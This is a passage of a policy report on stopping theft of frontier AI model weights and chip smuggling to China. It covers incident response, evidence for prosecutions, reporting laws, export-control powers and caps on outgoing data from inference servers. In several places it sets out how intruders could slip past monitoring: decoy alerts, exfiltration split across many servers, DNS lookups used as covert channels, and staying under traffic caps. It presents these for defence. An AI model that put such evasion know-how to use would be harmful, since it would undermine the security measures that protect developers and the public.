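An intruder who can easily set off alerts could also use them as decoys. Triggering 500 false alarms would cost the company $10 million in holds and keep its reviewers busy during the real theft. Reviewers should therefore treat a sudden rise in false alarms as suspicious in itself, and start with the transfers that could do the most damage.

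### The first hours

A connection that carries 10 gigabits a second can move a 2-terabyte file in about 27 minutes. The company therefore has to act before it knows whether the alert is right, and its first step should be one it can undo an hour later. For example, an engineer can suspend a credential or close an outgoing connection, and a warehouse manager can keep a crate off the lorry. Wiping a server or deleting a customer's account is irreversible and may destroy evidence.

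Staff should next preserve that evidence. They should disconnect a suspect machine from the network but leave it running, because its memory may hold the intruder's programs and encryption keys, which disappear when the power goes off. They should also stop the automatic deletion of old logs and copy the logs to storage that no suspect account can alter. A specialist can then make a forensic image, which is an exact copy of a disk, and compute its hash, a short number calculated from all the data in the image. If anyone later changes even one character in the image, the hash will no longer match. For chip transfers, staff should keep the crates, labels, serial numbers, shipping papers and any camera footage.

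The team can then work out what was taken. For weights, it compares the amount of data sent with the size of the file, allowing for the possibility that the intruder may have compressed it. It also needs to know whether the copy was complete, which version of the model it was, and, if the file was encrypted, whether the intruder could get the key. For chips, it checks serial numbers against the chips still in the building.

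An intruder may have used a model without taking any weights. In April 2026, Bloomberg reported that a small group had gained unauthorised access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had released only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. The group reportedly got in through the systems of an Anthropic contractor. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence that the access went beyond those systems.

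People with this kind of access can send the model questions and read its answers, but the weights stay on the developer's servers. The developer can close the account, but it can't take back what the users have learned or built, or any answers they have saved for distillation. The answers contain far less data than the weights. Someone who drew 100 tokens a second without a break for two weeks would collect about half a gigabyte of text, a thousandth of the size of a weight file compressed to 500 gigabytes. Investigators should still check whether the same credentials could read weight storage, because an intruder who has one kind of access may look for the other.

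Whoever is on duty needs to know in advance what they are allowed to do. An engineer who sees model weights being transferred out at three in the morning should be able to cut the connection without an executive's approval. Restarting the transfer should be harder, and might require approval from two people, neither of whom has a sale or deadline that depends on it.

Divided authority has slowed the US government's response to Megaspeed, which the Commerce Department began investigating in 2024. Other agencies proposed blacklisting the company, but Commerce didn't act, according to International Business Times UK's *US Suspended Chip-Smuggling Probe Into Firm*, which relays a New York Times report. Commerce didn't blacklist Megaspeed until November 2026, according to Schneider's *Jensen Returns*.

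Investigators also have to avoid warning the suspect, who may destroy evidence or move the weights or chips. If an intruder may be reading the company's email and chat, the team should discuss the incident by phone or on separate accounts. Stopping a transfer can also alert the suspect. The company should usually stop a transfer of weights anyway, but with chips it can sometimes wait and watch.

Investigators may need to keep parties other than the suspect out of an inquiry. International Business Times UK reports that in August 2025 Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, emailed the agents investigating Megaspeed to ask for a meeting. Some agents feared the contact could compromise the case, since they hadn't ruled out Nvidia as a subject. Teter said Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls at Commerce, had given him permission. A congressional summary of Teter's testimony in December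 2026 supports this, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback*. It adds that officials told him it would be "highly unusual" to share details of an open investigation.

Commerce later paused its inquiry at the Justice Department's request. The New York Times didn't establish that Nvidia had improperly influenced the pause. But a supplier has records that investigators need and may also have broken the law, so investigators should ask it for documents without telling it what they suspect. Similarly, American banks must normally report a suspicious payment to the Treasury within 30 days and may not tell the customer they have done so.

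### Evidence for a prosecution

Comparing records from several companies can reveal a diversion that one company's records don't show. The indictment of Greg Lui, a California technology executive, cites a purchase order to an American manufacturer for 27 servers with H100 chips, at about $7.6 million. According to the Los Angeles Times article *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026), a packing list shows the servers going from the Los Angeles area to Kuala Lumpur. Soon afterwards, an alleged co-conspirator told a Malaysian official by email that all 27 had gone to China. Prosecutors also say that two Malaysian shipping companies paid Lui's firm more than $176 million in 2024.

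The manufacturer might have found nothing wrong with the purchase order or the packing list. These documents became evidence of a crime once prosecutors could compare them with the email and the bank records. Prosecutors filed the indictment in September 2026, so a supplier that deleted its 2024 correspondence after a year would have had little to give them. Schneider mentions a five-year limit on prosecuting past export violations, so five years is a sensible minimum for keeping such records.

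The law firm Morrison Foerster advises data centres to log who used their systems, when and from where, because investigators may need these records later. The firm warns that an investigation can begin with a whistleblower, a cargo detention or a routine inspection, and that the government may quickly order a company to preserve documents or ask to copy its devices. A company that has already copied its devices can comply without shutting down the machines it needs.

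Courts can exclude evidence that investigators obtained improperly. EconoTimes reports that a judge excluded key evidence in one of five American chip-smuggling prosecutions, but it doesn't name the case, describe the evidence or give the judge's reasons. Without those details, we can't tell whether a company could have avoided the mistake.

In the case of Linwei Ding, the former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets, the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part Motion to Suppress* describes how 18 police officers and FBI agents came to his door with a search warrant at about six on a Saturday morning. They questioned him for three hours in the back of an unmarked vehicle, according to MLex's *Judge suppresses statements made to FBI during interrogation of ex-Google engineer* (2025). The judge found that the agents had violated his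 Miranda rights, which require police to warn suspects in custody that they may stay silent. He barred prosecutors from using Ding's statements but let them keep what they found on his phone and computers, because Ding had given up his passwords voluntarily.

The prosecution survived because it had the devices. Miranda doesn't apply to an employer's own interviews, but a court may treat an employer as part of the government if it questions someone on police instructions. A company that suspects an employee should therefore secure the devices and logs it owns and get legal advice before questioning anyone.

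Evidence that someone took files may not show who they were meant for. A judge later overturned Ding's convictions for economic espionage but left the theft convictions in place, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*. Economic espionage requires proof that the thief meant to benefit a foreign government or knew that the theft would. A log of copied files can't establish either, so investigators also need messages, payments and business plans that point to a recipient.

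A smuggling case can also run into trouble for reasons outside an exporter's control. In June 2026 the judge in the Houston case ordered prosecutors to give the defence unpublished White House papers on the H200 policy, and indicated that he would dismiss the case if they refused. The defence argued that the papers might help prove one defendant's innocence, while the Justice Department claimed they were privileged. Bloomberg Law's *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (2026) reports that the judge withdrew the demand on 15 June, in an order that also delayed the trial. The dispute was over what prosecutors had to disclose, and the judge didn't exclude any of their evidence.

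### Reporting a theft of weights

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both apply to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies that sign it commit to deadlines for reporting serious incidents.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended in 2026 | EU code of practice |
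|---|---|---|---|
| When a theft of weights counts | If it results in death or bodily injury | Largely the same definition as California's | As a serious cybersecurity breach, whether or not anyone is hurt |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours | 5 days after the developer becomes aware |
| If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |
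| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office |
| Later reports | None fixed | None fixed | Every four weeks while unresolved; a final report within 60 days of resolution |

The state laws set short deadlines for reporting, but their clauses on stolen weights require a report only once someone has been hurt. A foreign government that copied a frontier model might have it for a year before either clause required a report. From 2027, California will publish an annual anonymised summary of the reports it receives, but the summary will include few thefts of weights and so won't help much to establish the base rate.

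The EU code covers the theft itself. It also suits an investigation better, because the developer can send a short first report and correct it later. Fireworks took about a month to say that intruders had reached customers' unfinished weights, which is longer than any deadline in the table. A developer that waits until it is certain what was taken will often miss the deadline.

Under the EU's AI Act, a developer whose model is powerful enough to pose systemic risk must report serious incidents "without undue delay", even if it hasn't signed the code. But the act defines a serious incident by its harm to people, property, the environment, infrastructure or fundamental rights, and doesn't mention stolen weights. American stock-market rules may also apply, since they require listed companies such as Alphabet and Meta to disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it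 is material to investors.

The Mythos Preview incident would probably not have triggered the clauses on weights, since the users reportedly gained access only to the running model. It is less clear whether a company should treat such access as a serious cybersecurity breach under the EU code. Reporting it anyway would be a small burden and give regulators some idea of how often such access occurs.

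### Reports from insiders

Employees may notice a scheme that no detector would flag, especially when managers are running it. A bill in Congress, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, would pay them to report illegal chip exports. According to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, the Senate has passed it but the House still has to vote. Someone who gave BIS original information that led to a successful case would receive 10% to 30% of the fines collected, or $9.5 million to $28.5 million on a $95 million penalty.

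BIS would have 120 days after enactment to set up a secure website for reports. It would have to open a formal investigation of any credible report within 60 days and update the informant every 30 days while the investigation was active. Employers could not dismiss or harass employees for making lawful reports. Federal employees could not collect an award for information they came across in their jobs.

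The award depends on how much the government can collect, so the bill offers the most to employees of large companies such as server makers and distributors. The only employee of a shell company like Hao Global, which has virtually no assets to seize, would have much less reason to come forward. This bias may be sensible, because a shell company still has to buy its chips from a supplier whose compliance staff may have doubts.

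Large awards will also attract weak tips, and the base-rate calculation applies to these too. If BIS receives thousands of reports about competitors and former bosses, most will be wrong, and its agents will need a quick way to find the few with documents attached. Even a good tip may not lead to action in time to stop a shipment. The alleged rush of Super Micro servers to China took about three weeks, and the bill would allow BIS 60 days just to open an investigation. To use tips to stop shipments, an agency must be able to hold a shipment while it checks the tip.

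The bill doesn't cover stolen weights, so an employee who sees them leave a Californian developer has to rely on SB 53. It protects staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a specific and substantial danger to public safety or a violation of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. SB 53 offers no reward, and its special protection doesn't extend to a network technician with no safety role who notices a large file going out.

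## Blocking a transfer

A block is useful only if someone with the authority to order it can act before the transfer is complete. A security engineer can cut a connection in seconds, and may have to, since a fast line can carry a 2-terabyte model out in under half an hour. Blacklisting a chip buyer can take the US government two years, but may still be worth doing if the buyer would otherwise keep ordering chips.

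| What is moving | Way of stopping it | Who can use it | How fast it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Refuse outgoing connections by default | Developer or host | Already in force when the thief arrives |
| Weights | Revoke credentials or isolate the server | Security staff on duty | Seconds to minutes |
| Weights | Require two people to approve a copy | Developer | Before the copy starts |
| Chips | Refuse the sale | Chip maker, server maker or distributor | At once |
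| Chips | Deny a licence | BIS, after consulting other departments | Weeks or months, but the goods can't lawfully leave in the meantime |
| Chips | Notify the exporter that it needs a licence | BIS | When the letter arrives |
| Chips | Put the buyer on the Entity List, the US trade blacklist | A committee of government departments | On publication, often after a long inquiry |
| Chips | Issue a temporary denial order | BIS | On issue, without a hearing |
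| Chips | Seize the goods | Customs officers and federal agents | Immediately, if they can reach the crate |
| Rented computing | Suspend the tenant | Cloud provider | Minutes |

### Stopping a copy of the weights

A firewall can refuse every outgoing connection from the servers that hold the weights, except those to a short list of approved addresses. Engineers call this default deny. It blocks a transfer to any other address without anyone having to notice the theft or decide whether to stop it.

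The list of exceptions should admit only the developer's own cloud-storage accounts, because if it admits a whole service, a thief can open an account there and send the file to it. Even a request to look up a website's address can carry a few bytes of stolen data. The developer can't close the channel that carries answers to customers, so it needs other defences there, such as replaying a sample of the answers.

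Revoking an intruder's credentials is quick but may not stop a download that has already begun. Many systems check a password once and then issue a temporary token, which can stay valid for hours. At 10 gigabits a second, an intruder whose token has an hour left can copy a 2-terabyte file twice. The engineer therefore also has to cancel the tokens and end the open sessions.

Isolating the server works whichever account the intruder is using. The engineer moves the machine to a part of the network where it can reach only the investigators' computers. This interrupts whatever the server was doing. If it was answering customers, other servers can usually take over, but if it was one of hundreds training a model together, the whole run may stop and go back to its last saved checkpoint.

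Two-person approval is meant to stop insiders with authorized access to the system. The weights stay encrypted, and the software that holds the key releases it for a copy only after two people have approved the same file and destination. This stops one dishonest employee or a thief with one stolen account, but not an administrator who can rewrite the approval software or an intruder who controls both approvers' laptops. Approvers will stop reading the requests if they get forty a day, so a nightly backup to a fixed location should have standing approval, leaving only unusual copies for people to review.

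There is little public evidence of how often these measures stop a real theft. A company that blocks a connection has no reason to announce it, and may not know whether the cause was an attack or a badly configured program.

### The law on exporting weights

American export law briefly included a licence requirement specifically for model weights. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, added the weights of some advanced closed models (those whose developers have not published the weights) to the control list as 4E091. According to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, the control was to start with models trained on 10^26 operations or more.

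BIS published the rule in January 2025 and announced in May that it would not enforce it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that industry and allied governments had protested. The text stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months, which caused some confusion. Rosenbaum and Levitt's *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the announcement was itself a rule and that BIS should have submitted it to Congress. The office could not make BIS enforce anything.

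The November 2026 rule on remote access finally removed 4E091 and a linked provision that extended it to some weights produced abroad. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) quotes BIS as writing in the rule that the Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced".

The loss of 4E091 makes little difference to theft. Thieves would not have applied for a licence, and stealing the weights was already a crime, so the control would at most have given prosecutors one more charge. It would have mattered more for lawful holders. A developer might have needed a licence to put a closed frontier model in a foreign data centre or give a copy to a foreign partner. A Malaysian company now needs a licence to receive advanced chips, but no licence requirement applies specifically to the weights that run on them.

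The American government still has some general powers to block a transfer. Unpublished weights probably still count as technology or software under the export regulations, which exclude published information. If so, an American developer needs a licence to send them to a company whose entry on the Entity List covers everything under those regulations. Other rules restrict exports for certain weapons and military-intelligence uses, even when the item is on no control list. The Treasury can also freeze the American assets of people it sanctions and forbid Americans to deal with them.

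Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, the owner of a stolen trade secret can sue in federal court and ask for an order against its use. In extraordinary cases, the judge can have officers seize a copy before the thief knows about the lawsuit. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep the secret, and a company that left its weights on researchers' laptops might have trouble showing that it did.

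A court is too slow to interrupt an upload, but it can help if someone in its jurisdiction holds the copy. For example, a thief might store the file with an American cloud company, and a US judge could order the company to freeze the account. The same order would achieve very little against a laboratory in Shenzhen.

### Powers over chips

A seller can refuse an order without proof of wrongdoing. If it finds red flags it can't explain, it must either refuse the order or "advise BIS and wait", in the words of US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) guidance quoted by the Institute for Progress, a think tank. Waiting gives investigators time to look into the buyer, which a refusal may not.

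If the sale needs a licence, BIS can refuse to grant it. If it doesn't, BIS can impose a licence requirement on one exporter, without a new regulation, by sending an "is informed" letter. This notifies the company that a planned export needs a licence because of how the buyer may use the goods. BIS can also send a "red flag" letter, which doesn't stop the sale but prevents the exporter from claiming ignorance later.

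A single notice can block a large volume of exports, as happened with Nvidia's H20 chip. Nvidia designed the H20 to stay under the limits on sales to China, and in 2025 ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered about 1.3 million of them for more than $16 billion. IFP argued that the buyers would probably use the chips in supercomputers, which the rules already prohibited, and urged BIS to send an "is informed" letter. Shortly afterwards, Nvidia disclosed that the government had told it the exports fell under those restrictions. The November 2026 rule gives BIS the same power over chips bound for data centres that may serve restricted companies.

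The Entity List applies to every exporter at once. Officials from the departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, sometimes with the Treasury, vote on whether to add a company. Once a company is listed, exporters need a licence to send it the goods its entry covers, and BIS usually refuses. The list identifies companies by name, which is a weakness because a smuggler who can revive a dormant Texas company with a fake address can do it again under another name.

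Listing can also be slow. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list about 17 months before the Commerce Department blacklisted the company. The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026) reports that Megaspeed bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips over two years. Most of those chips had probably arrived before either decision. Megaspeed denies diverting any to China.

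BIS can move faster with a temporary denial order, which it can issue without hearing the other side if it believes a violation is imminent. The order bars the named party from taking part in exports covered by the regulations, and bars others from supplying it with covered goods or servicing them. It lasts up to 180 days, and BIS can renew it. According to Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power*, foreigners who help anyone evade the November rule could face temporary export prohibitions or be added to the Entity List. Commerce may also consider import restrictions against countries that tolerate evasion.

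Seizure is the only one of these powers that works on a buyer who ignores the law. Customs officers and federal agents can seize goods that they have probable cause to believe someone is exporting illegally, but only if the goods are within reach. Once servers are abroad, the US government depends on local authorities. In May 2026, for example, Taiwanese coastguards seized 56 servers from a group that had allegedly already sent 74 to China.

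### Licences by country

The November 2026 rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or moving between parties within them. It covers any use and any quantity, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States. Section 744.24 applies worldwide, but only when restricted companies get access to more than 12 million TPP. A data centre in Malaysia may therefore need to satisfy both rules.

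| Destination | Exempt from the country licence | How BIS treats applications |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil | Recipients with a headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States, if the supplier reports monthly | Case by case |
| United Arab Emirates | Government agencies and companies on an approved list | Presumption of approval |
| China, other arms-embargoed countries and Macau | No comparable exemption | Presumption of denial, except that BIS reviews some less powerful chips for China and Macau case by case |

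For the five countries, BIS considers American security and foreign policy, how well each country enforces its own export controls, and how closely it works with BIS. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the monthly reports on exempt sales must name the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, any further users, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. The reports are due by the first business day of the following month, so BIS may not learn of a sale until weeks after the servers have left.

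A few other exceptions remain, including one for chip manufacturing. A&O Shearman says shipments already in transit when BIS published the rule could continue under the old terms for 30 days. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. The Tech Portal says an earlier press account of the rule also listed Norway and South Africa, which don't appear in reports of the final version.

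BIS set separate terms for the United Arab Emirates in *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026). Since 10 July 2026, UAE government agencies, two UAE-based AI companies, and certain American AI companies and their subsidiaries have been able to receive advanced chips without a licence. The exemption for government agencies doesn't cover government-owned corporations or government contractors. The two UAE-based companies must become US companies by 6 April 2027 or apply to keep their exemption.

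The UAE exemption applies only if the ultimate consignee and every end user are approved, which makes it harder to abuse than the five countries' exemption. An American shell company like Hao Global might try to pass as an exempt buyer in Malaysia, but in the UAE it would have to be on the approved list. Approved companies also remain subject to BIS's restrictions on particular uses and users, so they can't freely rent out large amounts of computing to Chinese companies.

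The US has slightly loosened its restrictions on chip exports to China. In January 2026, BIS began reviewing license applications for Nvidia's H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips case by case, if the exporter meets certain security requirements (*Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China*, 2026).

### Suspending a tenant

A cloud provider can stop a tenant by disabling its log-ins and pausing its machines. The provider can do this without going to court or getting a licence, as long as its contract allows suspension during an investigation. If the tenant turns out to be honest, the provider can restart the work.

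A suspended tenant keeps whatever it has already downloaded. A training run periodically saves checkpoints, and a tenant that copies each one to its own storage loses only the work done since the last copy. Suspension is therefore most useful early in a run, and on the final day it may deny the tenant almost nothing.

If the provider mistakenly stops a legitimate tenant's work, the cost depends on what the tenant was doing. At $2 per chip-hour, 757 idle H100s cost about $36,000 a day, which the provider can refund. A tenant whose customers use its model all day also loses business, which the refund wouldn't cover. When the provider is unsure, it can refuse new capacity and block large outgoing files while keeping the existing service running.

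### How many chips get through

The most detailed public estimate of smuggling comes from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. CNAS estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. Smuggled chips supplied an estimated 1% to 40% of the training capacity China acquired that year, and about 10% at the median.

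The range is wide because nobody can count the shipments. The researchers modeled two routes. In one, shell companies buy small quantities from resellers in third countries. In the other, smugglers set up real cloud companies, order in bulk from server makers and send part of the stock on to China. The researchers didn't know how many such fronts exist or how much each one orders, so they ran the model many times with different plausible values and reported the spread of the results. Where they could, they used figures from known cases.

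CNAS's other evidence suggests a similar scale. In three Chinese online marketplaces, CNAS found 132 listings for controlled chips, which implied a total stock of around 100,000 H100s. The founder of a Chinese start-up separately estimated that the country had more than 100,000. But sellers have a reason to exaggerate, and several may advertise the same servers. CNAS calls the listing data patchy and likely unreliable.

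The American prosecutions since then can be used to check this estimate, though they don't add up to a newer national one. In the indictment of Greg Lui, 27 eight-chip servers cost $7.6 million, or about $35,000 per chip. At that price, the $510 million worth of servers that prosecutors say went to China in the Super Micro case would contain about 14,500 chips. That is about a tenth of CNAS's median for a whole year, allegedly moved by one scheme in about three weeks. The number would be lower if the servers held newer, more expensive chips, and no court has yet ruled on the total. Still, the case makes the bottom of the range look unlikely, at least for 2025.

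The value of the controls lies in the chips they kept out, which these figures don't include. The H20 orders give some idea of the demand. Three companies wanted 1.3 million chips, about nine times the median estimate for smuggling in 2024, even though the H20 is much slower than an H100 at training. Without the controls, Chinese companies would probably have bought far more H100s than smugglers brought in. So the controls appear to have stopped most of the trade, although enough chips were smuggled to supply several large training clusters.

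### Where the buyers went

Buyers have responded to each restriction by moving to whatever it didn't cover. After the first controls in October 2022, Nvidia sold China the H800, a modified H100, until the US blocked that too. Some buyers then used front companies in third countries, and others rented chips there.

Renting chips remotely may now matter more than smuggling them. In *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, Singh cites an Institute for Progress forecast that remote access could account for a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. The forecast isn't directly comparable to CNAS's 10%, which covers only training capacity acquired in 2024. Singh also mentions a social-media post in which Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had developed their latest models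 on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are barred from China. Even if he is right, the companies could have rented the chips lawfully.

Each part of the November rule covers cases that the other misses. A Chinese company that moves its rental from Malaysia to a country with no licence requirement is still subject to the worldwide limit, and a smuggler who lies about who will use the chips still needs a licence to get them into Malaysia, unless the smuggler can pass as an American company. Evaders could respond by hiding the customer better, using several unconnected providers or turning to chips made outside American control.

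Blocking a transfer of servers is still useful if the buyer rents computing power instead, because the defender gets another chance to stop them. A rental provider can cut off the buyer's access, which it couldn't do if the buyer were running smuggled servers in its own building. This only helps if the provider is honest and checks who its customers are.

Advance notice reduces this advantage. Controls on high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips, leaked nearly six months before they took effect in December 2024. According to IFP, Huawei used the time to stockpile a year's supply. The Tech Portal cites a Reuters report from 12 November 2026 that Chinese AI companies were trying to secure overseas data-centre capacity ahead of the remote-access rule. The delay in issuing that rule may have been partly political. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council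 had written the rule and directed its release, which WilmerHale took as a sign that the government was divided over issuing it.

A block can tip off a single buyer in the same way. A buyer that a supplier refuses may order again through a company with a new name and better paperwork. A seller that suspects smuggling should therefore report it before explaining a refusal to the buyer, so that agents have a chance to watch the scheme first, as they did in the New Jersey relabelling case.

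### Wrongful blocks and lost sales

BIS has tried to avoid shutting down honest data centres. Its decision not to enforce the Diffusion Rule left exporters unsure whether they still needed a licence to sell advanced chips to Chinese-owned companies outside China. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May, confirmed that they did and that the requirement dated from November 2023.

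By then a year had passed. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reports that it was unclear how many chips had been shipped in the meantime. Export law normally forbids people to use, store or service goods they know were exported illegally, so a strict reading could have stopped work at sites whose operators thought they had complied. Until BIS tells them otherwise, the guidance does not require "bona fide operators" who otherwise comply with the export rules to stop using, storing, disposing of or servicing the chips.

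This protected tenants from a sudden interruption over confusion that BIS had caused, but it also left in place chips that might never have received a licence. Rosenbaum and Levitt point out that BIS didn't define "bona fide operators" or give a timetable. The November rule has since superseded part of the guidance by requiring operators that already provide a significant volume of computing to restricted companies to obtain a licence by February 2027 to continue. Morrison Foerster call some of BIS's statements about the legality of earlier deployments contestable.

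Broad rules also affect companies that nobody suspects. Holland & Knight note that the November rule requires factories to get a licence before transferring certain advanced chips for designers that lack "approved" or "authorized" status. Designers with headquarters in Israel can't qualify as "authorized", so any that BIS hasn't already approved face immediate disruption.

Blocking a transfer can cause large commercial losses. Nvidia expected a charge of up to $5.5 billion from the H20 restriction, according to an April 2025 Reuters report cited by CNAS. The restriction left Nvidia with chips designed for a market it couldn't sell to. In July 2025, after about three months, the government said it would allow the sales again.

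Nvidia lobbied against the remote-access rule and said it would backfire on the United States, according to The Tech Portal. Its former chief executive Jensen Huang had long argued that selling more chips in China would benefit America. The usual argument is that customers who can't get American chips will buy Chinese ones, which gives Huawei the revenue and software developers it needs to catch up. President Trump accepts part of this argument. On the day the rule came out, he defended sales of less advanced chips as "a good thing", according to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*.

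Supporters of the rule give more weight to security than to sales. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, argued in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that the rule would help protect America's lead in AI. IFP had answered the commercial argument more directly in 2025, arguing that Nvidia could sell every chip it could make, so factory capacity not used for Chinese orders would go to other customers. IFP also expected Huawei to run short of components, and CNAS found that only two of 22 Chinese-trained models had used Chinese chips.

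IFP's reply is convincing for chips that Nvidia has yet to make, but not for finished H20s, which had few other buyers. The evidence on Huawei is also more than a year old, and blocking American chips gives Chinese companies a stronger reason to improve their own. For rented computing, data-centre owners in South-East Asia bear most of the loss. Owners with other customers waiting can rent the chips out again quickly, but one that built a site around a single Chinese tenant may have nobody else to rent to.

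## Delaying a transfer

A developer can limit how fast data leaves its inference servers, but it can't block all outgoing data without shutting down the service. An upload cap slows a thief far more than it slows customers, because a model's weights are much larger than its answers. A 500-token answer is about 2 kilobytes of plain text, so 1,000 gigabytes of weights are as large as about 500 million answers.

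### How much time a cap buys

Suppose a developer lets 800 gigabytes a day out of its data centre, which is enough for 400 million of those answers. A thief who used the whole allowance could copy a 1,000-gigabyte model in 30 hours. Over an uncapped connection of 10 gigabits a second, the same copy would take 13 minutes. Compressing the weights would shorten both times.

A thief can avoid notice by using only the part of the cap on outgoing data that customers leave unused. Taking all of it would leave none for customers, whose complaints would soon alert the developer. If the cap is 800 gigabytes a day and the service normally sends 200, the thief can take the other 600 without slowing anyone down, and finish copying one terabyte of weights in 40 hours. The developer should therefore set the cap only a little above normal traffic and accept that customers will sometimes have to wait on busy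 days.

A developer with several data centres also has to limit the total data leaving them. If each of four sites has its own 800-gigabyte cap, a thief who controls all four can take a different quarter of the file from each. Dividing a single allowance between the sites avoids this, and it also slows a thief who has broken into only one.

| Arrangement | Data the thief can send per day | Time to copy 1,000 GB |
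|---|---|---|
| No cap, 10-gigabit connection | 108,000 GB | 13 minutes |
| Four sites capped at 800 GB each, all compromised | 3,200 GB | 7.5 hours |
| One site capped at 800 GB, whole allowance used | 800 GB | 30 hours |
| Four sites capped at 200 GB each, one compromised | 200 GB | 5 days |
| One site capped at 800 GB, of which customers use 720 GB | 80 GB | 12.5 days |
| One site capped at 800 GB, with inference verification | 4 GB | 250 days |

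The last row applies the 200-fold slowdown that Rinberg and colleagues reported for inference verification, in which a trusted server replays a sample of the model's answers to check them. The slowdown holds only if everything that leaves the site is an answer that the server might check. If a tenth of the daily allowance, or 80 gigabytes, is set aside for logs and engineers' files, the thief can use that share to finish the transfer in 12.5 days.

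A developer can lower the cap by sending less data for each answer. Many services send each token as soon as the model produces it, and the addressing information on each message can be ten times the size of the text inside. Sending ten tokens at a time removes most of that waste. The developer could also put a weak model outside the protected servers to predict what the strong model will write, so that the strong model's servers send only corrections. These methods work for text, but a minute of ordinary video takes up as much space as nearly 20,000 text answers, so a company that generates video needs a much higher cap.

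### Three speeds of theft

Rinberg and colleagues divide thefts by how much time the defender has to respond. The fastest finish before anyone can intervene. In their example, an intruder controls 10,000 servers and each leaks a ten-thousandth of the weights. For a 1,000-gigabyte model, that is 100 megabytes per server, which might not trigger an alarm on any one machine. Intermediate thefts take days or weeks, so an incident team has time to find and stop them. The slowest take months or years, by which time the model may no longer be worth having.

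A cap on total traffic slows the fastest kind of theft to an intermediate speed, and verification is meant to slow it further. A thief who sends data slowly enough to escape detection may end up with an outdated model.

How long a thief can usefully wait depends on how soon a similar model becomes freely available. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that open models trail the best closed ones by about four months. A thief who needed 250 days to copy a new closed model would therefore finish about four months after an open model of similar ability came out. To make a theft last four months, the developer would have to limit the thief to about 8 gigabytes a day, or 1% of the 800-gigabyte allowance. The minimum slowdown that Rinberg and colleagues give for their techniques, 100-fold, would be just enough.

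The four-month estimate is for general ability, and a closed model may keep its lead for much longer in a particular skill. The thief may also have a head start, because developers often use a new model internally before they release it, and an intruder already on the servers can begin copying then.

A model can lose its commercial value and still be dangerous. Customers compare a model with its rivals, so its price falls when better ones appear. But a model that can guide someone through making a pathogen will still be able to do so a year later. An equally capable open model would make the theft matter less, though the open model may lack that ability, for example because its developer left certain biology papers out of the training data.

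A delay somewhat reduces the danger from hacking. If a thief needed eight months to copy a model with the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview, software makers could spend those months fixing the flaws the model finds, but many hospitals and factories would still be running the old software.

### Caps in practice

Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections*, published in May 2025, announced limits of this kind. It describes more than 100 security controls for a new level of protection, including "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold weights. In a passage quoted by the website AI for Less Suffering, the company said it expected to lower the limits until even a thief who had badly compromised its systems would find it very difficult to copy the weights before being detected.

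The announcement gives no figure for the limit, so outsiders can't calculate how long a theft would take. Anthropic designed this level of protection mainly against criminals and other non-state attackers. The Anthropic report on the controls also allows the company to change them, or to switch them off for a model that turns out not to need them.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter measure. Its control *SC 7.10* calls for a physical limit on the data leaving a "weight enclave", an isolated group of machines with direct access to the weights. The SL5 Task Force, which drafts security requirements for AI data centres, wrote the standard for level 5, the highest on RAND's scale. It starts with measures that companies must plan years ahead, such as those involving buildings and hardware.

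An intruder who has taken over the servers may be able to change a limit set in software, but those servers don't control a separate device or the capacity of a slow physical link. For example, a link that can't carry more than 74 megabits a second limits transfers to 800 gigabytes a day, whatever the intruder does to the servers.

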